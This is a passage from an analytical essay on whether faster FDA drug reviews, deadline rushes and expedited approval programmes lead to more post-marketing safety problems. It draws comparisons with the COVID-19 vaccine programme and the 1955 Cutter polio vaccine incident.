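*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used the FDA's internal database to study 219 drugs submitted on or after 21 November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received a new boxed warning. Neither outcome was related to how close to the deadline the FDA approved the drug, or to how many patients took part in its trials.

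An internal database should contain fewer errors, and problems had at least six years to emerge after each drug reached the market. However, a sample that starts in November 1997 leaves out almost every drug approved in the first five years of deadlines. In Grabowski and Wang's sample of drugs approved from 1992 to 2002, five of the 12 that later left the market were approved in 1997. The 2017 study therefore could not detect an effect limited to those early years, when the FDA was still adjusting to the new system.

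Its data did show that priority drugs, which have the shortest review deadline, were 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a later boxed warning. The difference may not be due to faster review, because priority drugs treat more serious conditions, for which, as the FDA team put it, "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable" (quoted in Mezher, 2017, *FDA Officials*).

The team concluded that reviewers may be unable to foresee these problems from the evidence available before approval. If so, a longer review would not help, because officials would only have more time with the same trial data. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 and its trials involved 3,000 people. There is about a 74 per cent chance that nobody in the trials had liver failure, in which case reviewers could not find the danger in the data however long they looked. Extra time can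 only help reviewers find dangers that already appear in the data or improve the wording of the label.

### The December surge

Carpenter and his critics argued about formal deadlines, which companies and the FDA negotiate. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked for informal ones. They collected approval dates from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, in most cases from 1980 to 2014 or later. Regulators gave 18.6 per cent of all approvals in December, two and a half times the average for the other months. Approvals also rose towards the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

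Formal rules do not explain this pattern. Target review times differ from country to country, and the FDA reports its output by a financial year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think officials are finishing pending reviews before a break.

In the study, drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in the same year (23 per cent in the United States and 18 per cent in the European Union). Doctors, patients and companies send these reports to regulators. Drugs approved at the end of a month had a similar excess in the United States and a smaller one in the European Union.

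December drugs could differ from others for reasons unrelated to haste, and Cohen and colleagues tested several:

- Officials might leave the hardest cases until the end of the year. But December drugs were no more novel than others, either in their chemistry or in the part of the body's machinery they acted on.
- Companies might time weak applications so that they fell due in December. The researchers used application dates, which they had for 1,890 American drugs, to work out when each decision was due. They found no surge of applications due in December, and those drugs had no more adverse effects than the rest.
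- A popular drug attracts more reports simply because more people take it. When the researchers allowed for the number of prescriptions in the American data, the December excess did not shrink.

They also found that the excess was larger in years when regulators left more approvals until December. A nine-percentage-point rise in December's share of the year's approvals was associated with 10 per cent more reports per December drug. This fits the overload explanation, which also had the best support in the studies of factories and mines.

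The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of tests suggests. In the main American comparison, the 95 per cent range for the December excess runs from about zero to 50 per cent. The analysis counts each drug once for every disease it treats, so a drug with many uses can appear many times, and the margins of error are not adjusted for this. The American reports begin in 2004, so for a drug approved in 1985 they reflect how doctors used it two decades later and provide little evidence about its first label.

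One of the study's own checks used drugs that the FDA approved in the week before Lunar New Year, a holiday that should not matter to American officials. Those drugs had no significant excess of reports overall. But in an appendix that counts only reports of deaths, they had about two-thirds more than other drugs, a statistically significant excess that was larger than December's. A holiday rush can't explain this, so other differences between drugs may be producing some of the holiday and December effects as well.

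Cohen and colleagues converted the December excess into deaths:

77 drugs approved each December × 1,200 reports per drug × 20% ≈ 18,500 extra reports

18,500 extra reports × 7.6% that involve a death ≈ 1,400 deaths a year

They assumed that regulators would have approved the same drugs anyway, but with better labels and doses, and they counted only reports that named the drug as the main suspect. Other scenarios gave figures as high as 9,000. The 7.6 per cent comes from American reports, but they applied it to Europe too.

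The estimate of 1,400 deaths is best read as an illustration. Doctors report suspected adverse effects, and a patient who dies while taking a cancer drug may have died of cancer. But many adverse effects go unreported, which would make the true number higher. The same calculation with the American range of zero to 50 per cent gives between zero and about 3,500 deaths. The calculation also leaves out the patients whom December drugs helped. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that if regulators are generally too cautious, a laxer review could do more good than harm.

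### Does the length of the review matter?

A deadline can cause a last-minute rush in a review of any length, so the effect of short reviews has to be studied separately. Two studies of that effect used the same FDA collection of adverse reaction reports and reached different conclusions.

Mary Olson of Tulane University studied 310 new drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the US government agency that helped to fund the work, reports that a review ten months shorter was associated with a 12 per cent increase in serious reactions in the drug's first two years on sale, and an 11 per cent increase in reactions that led to hospital treatment or death. The 310 drugs had 96,751 serious reactions, about 312 each, so 12 per cent is about 37 extra reports for an average drug.

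Grabowski and Wang studied 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002 and found no significant link between review time and serious reactions. Deaths were a partial exception. When they assumed that each month of review had the same effect, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug per year. The link disappeared when they gave less weight to the few very long reviews or when they looked only at drugs submitted after the Act.

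The two teams studied mostly the same drugs, so their choice of data and controls probably explains much of the disagreement. Grabowski and Wang counted only reactions reported by health professionals, whereas Olson's data included reports from patients. The average drug in Grabowski and Wang's study had about 60 serious reports a year, or roughly 170 over the period they followed it, far fewer than the 312 in Olson's shorter period.

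The teams also adjusted differently for how widely doctors prescribed each drug. Olson used a national household survey of medical care, while Grabowski and Wang used sales to pharmacies and hospitals, which should be a better guide for injected drugs. Olson's sample also went back to 1990, when reviews averaged 31 months, and 31 per cent of its drugs had entered review before the Act. Only 18 per cent of Grabowski and Wang's observations came from such drugs, so they had fewer slow reviews to compare with the fast ones.

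Grabowski and Wang also included how long each drug had been on sale abroad before its American launch, a factor AHRQ does not list for Olson. A drug with a year's head start abroad had about 20 fewer serious reports a year than one launched first in the United States. Use abroad had already revealed some of the dangers, so the FDA and American doctors could take them into account.

Whether to control for earlier sales abroad depends on the question. If the aim is to learn whether quick reviewers do worse work, those sales are a separate influence, and Grabowski and Wang were right to remove it. But faster American reviews are one reason so many drugs now reach American patients first. Without foreign experience, a drug could be riskier for its first American users even if the FDA reviewed it as carefully as before. An estimate of the full effect of speed on those patients should include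 this loss of experience, and a study that controls for it will tend to underestimate the danger.

Both studies found that priority drugs had more serious reactions. In Grabowski and Wang's model, priority status added about 57 serious reports a year to an average of 60. That is much larger than the effect Olson found for review speed. Because priority drugs also get the fastest reviews, even a small error in adjusting for novelty could make faster review look dangerous.

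Neither study found much evidence that the Act had made drugs riskier beyond any effect of review speed. Research cited by Grabowski and Wang found that the proportion of new drugs later withdrawn was the same before and after the Act. Extra reviewers may have made up for the lost time, or the rushed drugs may have been too few to change the average.

### Deadlines as distinct from speed

An FDA team can finish a review in five months with weeks to spare, or take ten months and still be arguing about the label in the last few days before the deadline. Olson measured the length of the review, as did Grabowski and Wang, while Carpenter measured how close the decision came to the deadline. The evidence that shorter reviews make drugs less safe is weak. Even Olson's estimate, the less favourable to short reviews, links a ten-month cut in review time to 12 per cent more adverse reactions, and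 the entire review of a priority drug now takes less than ten months.

Approval just before a deadline seems to have a larger effect on safety, though this is disputed. Carpenter's corrected figures imply that about nine more of the 88 near-deadline drugs had a severe safety problem than would have at the other drugs' rate. According to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, a different team, Downing and colleagues, also found more safety problems among near-deadline approvals, but fewer after reviews of under 200 days. The result for short reviews is the opposite of what we would expect if speed itself were the danger.

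However, drugs approved near a deadline could have more safety problems than those approved quickly even if reviewers always had enough time. Reviewers probably finish straightforward applications early and spend the remaining time on drugs that worry them. If so, the FDA's critics would be blaming deadlines for problems that come from the drugs themselves.

To check this, Carpenter and colleagues matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved after the same number of months before the Act, when there was no deadline, and they report that the link held. But the FDA approved few drugs that quickly before 1992, so close matches must have been scarce, and the errors that Schick and colleagues reported in the data also weaken this check. The December results help because officials rush then for reasons unrelated to any one drug. They also support the link, but the odd Lunar New Year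 result makes them less convincing.

On balance, rushing to finish a review before its deadline is a more plausible danger than a short review. If so, slowing every review would make patients wait longer for all drugs, even though most drugs do not need the extra time. It would make more sense to let officials postpone the few decisions that are still in doubt at the deadline. The FDA's proposed terms for renewing the Act from late 2027 include a small step in this direction. Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a new one-time extension of the deadline, which the FDA could grant when a company responds to faults found in a factory inspection, but not because a reviewer is still unsure about a side effect.

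## Are drugs approved on less evidence followed by more safety problems?

Review deadlines affect only the last months of a drug's path to market. The FDA's expedited programmes save most of their time earlier, during human testing, which takes years. In *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023) measured the time from a company's application to start human tests to its application to sell the drug, for 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. The median was 7.2 years for drugs outside the programmes that speed up development, 5.2 years for those with a breakthrough therapy designation and 4.9 years for those with accelerated approval. Priority review saves only about four months. Companies save years partly by running shorter, smaller or simpler trials, so the FDA knows less about the drug when it decides whether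 to approve it.

### What each programme changes

The FDA has four long-standing expedited programmes for drugs that treat serious conditions, and in 2025 it added a voucher for products that serve national priorities.

| Programme | What the FDA offers | Shorter review? | Less evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority review | A decision in six months instead of ten | Yes | No |
| Fast track | More meetings, and review of the application in parts as the company finishes them | Sometimes | Not formally |
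| Breakthrough therapy | The same, plus advice from senior officials on trial design | Sometimes | Not formally, but trials tend to be simpler |
| Accelerated approval | Approval on an early measure, such as tumour shrinkage, with confirming trials later | Not by itself | Yes |
| National priority voucher | A decision in one to two months | Yes | Not formally |

Accelerated approval formally relaxes only the requirements for evidence that a drug works. Safety evidence usually shrinks too, because a trial that measures tumours needs fewer patients than one that counts deaths and can stop much sooner.

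It is less clear whether breakthrough therapy designation also lowers the amount of evidence needed for approval. Wong and colleagues write that it allows approval on preliminary evidence. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022), which has a co-author at the FDA, stresses that the legal standard is the same for every drug. Both may be right, because an official can advise a company that a trial without a control group will be enough, which satisfies the law but leaves reviewers with less to examine.

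Most expedited drugs go through more than one programme. Zhu and Liu (2022), in *Association of expedited review programmes with postmarketing safety events of new drugs*, studied 338 drugs approved between 2007 and 2017. Of these, 181 had used at least one expedited programme, and three-fifths of those had used more than one. All 44 drugs with breakthrough designation had also used another programme, as had all but three of the 42 with accelerated approval. Studies of a single programme therefore usually measure the combined effect of several.

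### Decisions in one to two months

The FDA announced the national priority voucher in June 2025 for products that serve goals such as responding to a health crisis, making drugs in the United States or lowering their cost. The FDA says in *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* that approval standards are unchanged and that reviewers discuss their recommendations with a panel of senior officials. The agency can also combine a voucher with accelerated approval.

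BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the first four approvals all came within two months. They were for an extended-release antibiotic first approved in 2002, a higher dose of the weight-loss drug semaglutide, a combination of two myeloma drugs, and a new use for the lung cancer drug Hernexeos. None was a new molecule, and doctors already had experience with these medicines, which makes a very short review less risky than it sounds.

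Hernexeos is the most worrying of the four because the FDA reviewed it quickly on limited evidence. The FDA had approved it in August 2025 for patients who had already tried another treatment. In January 2026 its maker, Boehringer Ingelheim, applied to sell it for untreated patients, and the FDA granted accelerated approval six weeks later. The evidence included an early-stage trial in which tumours responded in 76 per cent of untreated patients (BioSpace, *Boehringer Wins Speedy Lung Cancer Approval Under Commissioner’s Priority Program*, 2026).

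Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation, told Newsday that a review of one or two months "just does not have scientific precedent" and that the FDA lacked the staff and money to do it properly. Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the FDA's drug centre in 2025, called the emphasis on speed "sophomoric" and said the aim should be efficiency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026). Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, complained that political leaders at the agency were making the decisions. The FDA says its product centres still make the decisions in the normal way.

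Reviewers sometimes missed the two-month target. Newsday cites a Reuters report that officials delayed two voucher reviews partly over safety concerns, including a patient's death. The FDA also took four months to review bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, and then rejected it. These cases suggest that the target did not force officials to approve drugs, but they do not show how carefully reviewers examined the drugs they approved.

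The programme's future is uncertain. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reported in November that the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers but none since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May. The health department said the pilot was continuing. The FDA lists eleven approvals between December 2025 and October 2026, too few and too recent for anyone to measure their safety.

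### What a small trial can miss

Suppose a drug seriously harms a proportion p of the people who take it. If n patients take it in a trial, the chance that none of them is harmed is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a trial with no cases leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

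p ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 patients has liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. At that rate, about 500 of 50,000 people who took the drug would have liver failure.

Trials for accelerated approval are often smaller than that. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* (Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2021) covers 32 uses of new drugs that received accelerated approval between 2009 and 2018. The pivotal trials, on which the FDA mainly relied, had a median of 164 patients for each use. If none of 164 patients suffers a particular harm, the 3/n rule still cannot exclude the possibility that it affects 1 patient in 55. Companies usually have safety data from other trials as well, so they can detect somewhat rarer harms than this.

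Ordinary approvals have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If a particular harm does not occur in a trial of 1,000 patients, it could still affect about 1 patient in 330.

The rule applies to harms that rarely happen without the drug. Heart attacks happen anyway, so researchers have to compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. If a drug doubled the rate of heart attacks during a trial from 1 to 2 per cent, the standard formula gives about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Without a control group, researchers could count the heart attacks but could not tell how many the drug had caused.

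*Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials* (Shepshelovich and Amir, 2018) reports that cancer drugs the FDA approved without a randomised trial were more likely to need later label changes for common side effects. The lack of a comparison group may explain this, since it could hide a common side effect, while small patient numbers alone would not.

Short trials also miss harms that take time to develop. In *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the results of 99 randomised cancer trials around the time of approval with later results from the same trials. The odds of a severe side effect were 1.09 times as high on the new treatment as in the control group at approval, and 1.29 times as high after longer follow-up. When Song and colleagues compared each trial with its own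 earlier results, the odds ratio had risen by about 10 per cent on average, and in 78 of 103 comparisons.

The new drugs may not have caused all of this increase. The increase was clear when Song and colleagues counted every severe event, but small and not statistically significant when they counted only events attributed to the treatment. Patients on an effective drug often stay on it longer, which gives them more time to have any kind of medical problem. Song and colleagues also had to leave out 230 trials that had not published an update.

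Of these 99 trials, 97 supported regular approvals, so early results can understate harm outside the FDA's quicker routes too. But the length of follow-up does seem to matter. An extra year of follow-up before approval was associated with a later rise in serious side effects that was about 14 per cent smaller. This is some of the most direct evidence that approving a drug on less mature data leaves more of its harm to be discovered afterwards.

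### Safety problems after approval

In the best-known study of drug safety after approval, published in 2017, Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs for a median of 11.7 years. The FDA had approved the drugs from 2001 to 2010. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports 123 later safety events, which affected 71 of the drugs (32 per cent). The events were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 FDA safety communications.

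Downing and colleagues then calculated rate ratios, which compare how often such events happened to different groups of drugs after adjusting for other characteristics. A ratio of 2 means twice as many events per drug per year. PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, a university library's page on the study, gives these results:

| Type of approval | Rate ratio | 95% range |
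|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15–4.21 |
| Approval near a review deadline | 1.90 | 1.19–3.05 |
| Review of under 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24–0.87 |

Reviewers may finish sooner with the drugs that worry them least. Review length would then partly reflect the FDA's doubts about a drug, so the last figure does not show that faster review makes drugs safer.

A priority drug approved at its six-month deadline counts as both a near-deadline approval and a short review. In a model of this kind, the ratios for the two (1.90 and 0.46) multiply, so the drug's expected rate of safety events is 0.87 times that of a drug with a long review that ended well away from a deadline. The excess of safety events after near-deadline approvals, which Carpenter and the FDA's economists disputed, would then matter mainly for drugs with longer reviews.

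The same arithmetic applies to accelerated approval. Of the 32 uses that Wallach and colleagues studied, 28 also had priority review, which is usually short. A drug given accelerated approval after a review of under 200 days would have an expected relative rate of new safety events of 2.20 × 0.46, or about 1.0. That is roughly the rate for a slowly reviewed drug with ordinary evidence, but more than twice the rate for a drug with ordinary evidence that the FDA reviewed just as quickly. The multiplication assumes that each factor has the same effect regardless of the others, and a study of 222 drugs is too small to test that well.

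Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim, also in 2017, counted changes to drug labels instead. They paired 96 expedited drugs with non-expedited drugs of the same therapeutic class that the FDA had approved within three years of them. The expedited drugs had 0.94 safety-related label changes a year and the others 0.68, or about one extra change every four years. Expedited drugs had a 48 per cent higher rate of changes to boxed warnings and contraindications (statements of who must not take the drug). Fewer than one in 20 of the changes to boxed warnings described a reduced risk. The study grouped the expedited routes together, so we cannot separate the effect of less evidence from that of a quicker review.

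*Expedited Approval Pathways and Potential Impact on Drug Postmarketing Safety Findings* (Moureaud, Kidd and Jones, 2021), a review by FDA staff, found five studies that compared expedited drugs with drugs approved in the ordinary way. All five reported more frequent, earlier or more serious safety findings for the expedited drugs. The reviewers thought the data inadequate to prove that the expedited programmes were the cause, but suggested that the FDA consider giving these drugs priority when it monitors safety.

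Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, followed 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took a safety action on 36 of them, or 69 per cent, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions only added warnings to the label. Six drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

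Mooghali and colleagues had no comparison group, so their figure of 69 per cent is no evidence that accelerated approval makes drugs more dangerous. A safety action of some kind is normal for a new drug. Pinnow, Amr and colleagues (2018) found that 70 per cent of 278 new drugs of all kinds had at least one safety update to their labels, over up to 13 years. The two studies used different periods and definitions, so the similar percentages do not prove that the cancer drugs were typical.

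### Sicker patients, newer drugs and closer monitoring

Expedited drugs treat sicker patients, which could explain a higher rate of harm, but severe disease does not by itself lead to many later warnings. Cancer patients are often very ill, yet in Downing's data safety events affected only 21.4 per cent of drugs for cancer and blood diseases, compared with 60 per cent of psychiatric drugs, as Fricker reports for the news site ecancer. The drugs in each of Mostaghim's pairs also came from the same therapeutic class, which removes much of the difference between diseases, though not between early and late stages of the same disease.

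Novelty does not look like the main explanation, although it could matter because nobody has experience with a drug that works in a new way. In *Post‐marketing safety‐related regulatory actions on first‐in‐class drugs*, the odds of a later boxed warning or safety withdrawal were 0.96 times as high for drugs with a new mechanism as for other new drugs. The 95 per cent range is 0.57 to 1.61, so a moderate effect is still possible.

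Closer monitoring is harder to rule out as an explanation. The FDA requires companies to keep studying drugs with accelerated approval, and people who look for side effects find more of them. In Mooghali's data, 12 of the 13 drugs whose confirming studies had to include safety analyses later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. But the agency may have required those analyses because it already had doubts about the drugs, which would produce the same pattern.

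The FDA converted the approvals of 33 of the 52 cancer drugs to regular ones after further study, and 26 of those drugs gained new warnings. Companies later withdrew the first approved use of 11 drugs, and only three of those gained new warnings. The converted drugs probably gained warnings more often because they had more trials and more patients. A count of warnings therefore partly measures how much doctors have used and studied a drug.

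Many warnings also add detail to a danger that the FDA already knew about. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) covers 214 drugs for rare diseases, 84 per cent of which had gone through an expedited programme. Thirty-one had a severe safety event after approval, but for 23 of them the event was a strengthening of an initial boxed warning. After adjustment for other factors, none of accelerated approval, priority review or breakthrough therapy predicted severe events. The best predictors were an initial boxed warning and approval for long-term use. However, the study had few non-expedited drugs for comparison.

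Mostaghim and colleagues found that the excess in label changes was at least as large for the most serious warnings. If closer monitoring were the only cause, the extra changes should be mostly minor, because serious harms are likely to come to light even without it. This favours a real difference in risk, although the range for the most serious warnings is wide, at 7 to 106 per cent.

A new warning means the system has caught a problem, and it protects patients from then on. But people who took the drug during the previous two or four years had no such warning, and a larger trial might have provided one in time for some of them. To find out whether they were worse off than patients on drugs approved through the standard process, researchers need the rate of harm per patient.

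### The breakthrough designation

Chandra and colleagues estimated the rate of safety problems for drugs with the breakthrough designation, which Congress created in 2012. They matched 60 breakthrough drugs with similar drugs from before 2012 that would probably have qualified. They also matched non-breakthrough drugs with similar earlier drugs, and compared the change in each group. This removes trends that affected all drugs, such as better reporting of side effects.

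The designation shortened late-stage development by 23 per cent. Reports of adverse events rose, but the rate per patient taking the drug did not rise detectably. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, gives the same results. This is the best evidence that the FDA can speed up development without making drugs more harmful, because the earlier studies did not count how many people took each drug.

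The study has a serious limitation, however, because it covers only the first two to six months after approval. The researchers chose this period so that they would know which disease doctors were treating, since companies often add further uses later. But in Downing's study, the median time from approval to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years, according to a blog of the medical journal BMJ. A harm that takes a year to develop could not have appeared in the newer study. Chandra and colleagues say they can rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent in the monthly rate, so there could still be an effect as large as the 12 per cent that Olson linked to shorter reviews. The study also matched the 60 breakthrough drugs with only 23 earlier drugs.

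Chandra and colleagues also found that the designation reduced the amount of rigorous evidence. The share of late-stage trials that were randomised fell by 16 percentage points, and the share that were double-blind, meaning that neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting the drug, fell by 45 points. They argue that simpler trials can recruit patients more easily and so may yield more complete data. That may be true of a drug's benefits when tumours shrink dramatically, but it does not help to separate side effects from symptoms of the disease.

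Zhu and Liu followed drugs for a median of nearly eight years and got a less reassuring result. At any given time, breakthrough drugs were 1.83 times as likely as others to have their first safety event. Unlike Chandra and colleagues, Zhu and Liu did not adjust for the number of patients taking each drug. Each study has a strength the other lacks, so a long study of harm per patient could settle the disagreement.

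Zhu and Liu's other results only loosely fit the idea that a short review is less of a problem than thin evidence. Drugs with priority review and no other programme had their first safety event later than ordinary drugs did (a ratio of 0.60), but their risk of a serious event was not clearly different. Drugs that used three or more programmes were 4.16 times as likely to have a serious event, but there were only 44 such drugs, and the range is wide, from 1.69 to 10.22. Accelerated approval had a ratio of 1.33 for any event, which was not statistically significant. Its range, 0.89 to 1.97, overlaps with Downing's, so the two results are compatible, and the true effect may well be smaller than a doubling.

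### How soon the missing evidence arrives

If thin evidence is the problem, the risk to patients depends on how quickly companies collect the missing evidence after approval. Eleven of the 52 cancer drugs Mooghali studied lost their first approved use, after exposing patients to side effects without a confirmed benefit. Six of those 11 also had a safety action.

Wallach and colleagues found that the FDA gave companies a median of 50 months after approval to report results from confirming trials, which followed patients for a median of 17 months. Companies also have to recruit the patients, and by the dates in the public trial register, the trials took a median of 44 months from start to finish. A company that starts its trial only after approval therefore needs most of the time it gets.

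The gap between approval and confirmation is shorter when the confirming trial is already under way when the FDA approves the drug, as it was for 15 of the 32 uses. Starting early costs the company money if the FDA then rejects the drug, but it does not delay patients' access. The confirming trials had a median of 520 patients. By the 3/n rule, a trial of that size with no cases of a particular harm could not rule out a rate as high as about 1 in 170. Rarer harms would be found only through reports from doctors and patients after the drug was in wide use.

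## Which fast programmes stayed safe, and why?

The COVID-19 vaccines are the strongest counter-example to the claim that speed causes accidents. They reached the public eleven months after Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence, far sooner than any drug with accelerated approval. They were also tested on far more people. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people in their main trial and Moderna about 30,000, compared with a median of 164 patients in the trials behind an accelerated approval. The best comparison is the first polio vaccine, which American officials licensed within hours in 1955, and which paralysed children who received one company's version.

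### How the COVID-19 vaccines were developed

A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more to develop. The company tests it in animals, then in fewer than 100 volunteers (phase 1), then in up to several hundred (phase 2) and finally in thousands (phase 3). The company normally reviews the results of each phase before paying for the next, and delays large-scale production until it expects to have a vaccine it can sell.

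In 2020 companies did much of this at the same time. Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January, and the first volunteer received it 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. In May the US government set up Operation Warp Speed to support six vaccines. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* reports that the government put in more than $18 billion, partly to buy hundreds of millions of doses before the trials had finished. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose the money it had spent on those doses, but no patient would have received them.

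Large trials also saved time and gave the companies more safety data. A phase 3 vaccine trial compares vaccinated participants with those who received a placebo, and it produces a result once a set number of participants have caught the disease. With ten times as many participants, cases accumulate about ten times as fast, and faster still during an epidemic. Larger trials would not save time in this way for a drug whose benefit takes years to appear. Recruiting so many people quickly was possible partly because the government could draw on existing resources, according to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*, an account of the network that ran several of the trials.

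*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an article that treats slow regulation as a choice, credits the speed to steps taken in parallel and not to scientific shortcuts. Auditors who questioned all six companies for GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that development had generally followed traditional practice, but the details are more mixed:

| Step | What the companies did | Source of the time saved |
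|---|---|---|
| Trial phases | Every company in phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1 | Parallel work |
| Production | Five of the six began making vaccine on a commercial scale before most had trial results | Parallel work |
| Review between phases | One company spent three weeks on its phase 2 data, when it might normally take six months | Faster work |
| Animal studies | At least half began human trials before finishing certain studies, and some relied on data from related vaccines | Partly parallel, partly omitted |
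| Choice of dose | One company did not look for the lowest effective dose | Omitted |
| Safety follow-up | About two months before authorisation, when a full licence typically needs at least six | Postponed |

Overlapping the phases was less risky than it sounds because all six companies collected early safety and antibody results from a small group before they injected thousands of people. Phase 1 was unfinished only because researchers were still following the first volunteers. The company that skipped the search for the lowest dose accepted that it might give people more vaccine than they needed.

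### The harms that trials missed

Soon after vaccination began on 14 December 2020, some people had anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. By January, American officials had recorded 11.1 cases per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. More than 70 per cent of the cases occurred within 15 minutes of the injection, so doctors could immediately connect them with the vaccine. The FDA had put a warning in the information sheets for both vaccines by the end of January.

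Even a trial of 44,000 people was too small to reveal this. About half received the vaccine, and at 11.1 cases per million, we would expect 0.24 cases among 22,000 people. The chance of seeing none is about 78 per cent. The trials had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines, who were probably at the highest risk.

Two other harms took longer to find. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which the FDA authorised on 27 February 2021, caused a rare combination of blood clots and low platelet counts. American officials paused its use on 13 April after six reports among nearly seven million doses, and lifted the pause ten days later with a new warning. Heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines mainly affected young men, who were among the last to become eligible. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, after Americans had received about 300 million doses of the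 two vaccines.

A slower programme with trials of the same size would probably also have missed the clots and the allergic reactions, because they were too rare. Four more months of follow-up would have revealed harms that take time to develop, but these appeared within minutes or weeks. Waiting would also have delayed vaccination during a pandemic in which the United States had recorded about 449,000 COVID-19 deaths by early February 2021.

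### The Cutter incident

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained virus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. Salk expected the amount of live virus to fall by the same proportion in each equal period of treatment:

V(t) = V₀ × e^(−kt)

V₀ is the amount of live virus at the start, t is the time and k is the rate of killing. On a logarithmic scale, the amount falls in a straight line over time. A manufacturer could measure the virus while there was still enough to detect, draw the line and extend it to a time when practically none should be left. The safety of the vaccine depended on this extrapolation because no test could find a few live particles in a large tank.

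Inactivation did not always follow Salk's straight line, because virus could survive inside clumps of cell debris that the formaldehyde did not penetrate. Some manufacturers had changed to glass filters that let more debris through. *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit* (Prabhu, 2021), a review of Offit's book, reports that all five companies making the vaccine had trouble reproducing Salk's line. Cutter Laboratories of California produced by far the most dangerous version, but its staff trusted it enough to give it to their own children.

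Tests on samples of the finished vaccine were not sensitive enough to make up for this. Suppose a batch contains one live particle per litre and a technician tests 100 millilitres. The chance that the sample contains no live particles is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. If the batch fills 100,000 one-millilitre doses, about 100 of them contain a live particle.

The results of the 1954 polio vaccine field trial came out on 12 April 1955, and the government licensed the vaccine within hours, according to *'Injections-While-You-Dance'*, a history of polio vaccine publicity. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) describes its release over the next few days. Officials approved most batches on the manufacturers' paper records, which was normal for such products. Before release, government laboratories finished their own live-virus tests in cell cultures on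 only about half the batches, and tests in monkeys on six.

The records covered only the batches that companies wanted to sell. A company that threw away three batches out of ten because they contained live virus would have sent the government records for only the other seven. Officials therefore could not see how often the process was failing, much as NASA's managers could not see the effect of cold while they looked only at flights with damage. The licensing rules also left out two requirements that, according to City Journal's *Why New Vaccines Are Scarce*, had applied during the field trial: manufacturers had to report any difficulty in killing the virus and produce 11 successive batches without live virus.

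The first report of a paralysed child, in Chicago, reached the Public Health Service on 25 April. By the next evening there were six cases, and on 27 April Cutter recalled its vaccine at the government's request. About 400,000 people, mostly schoolchildren, had already received it. Government epidemiologists Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases linked to the vaccine, of which 158 were paralytic and 11 fatal. Of the 204 people, 79 had received the injection, and the others were relatives or neighbours who had caught the virus. Offit later put the toll at 164 people severely paralysed and ten killed.

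Two batches accounted for 67 of the 98 cases that Langmuir and colleagues could trace to vaccine used in school clinics. But almost every other Cutter batch used in the clinics was also linked to at least one case, so the fault lay in the process rather than in a single bad tank.

### Parallel work and omitted work

The polio programme also saved time by working in parallel. In May 1954 the Public Health Service published provisional rules so that companies could make and store vaccine before the trial ended. Companies did the same with COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Early production did not by itself harm anyone in either case, because the doses stayed in storage until officials released them.

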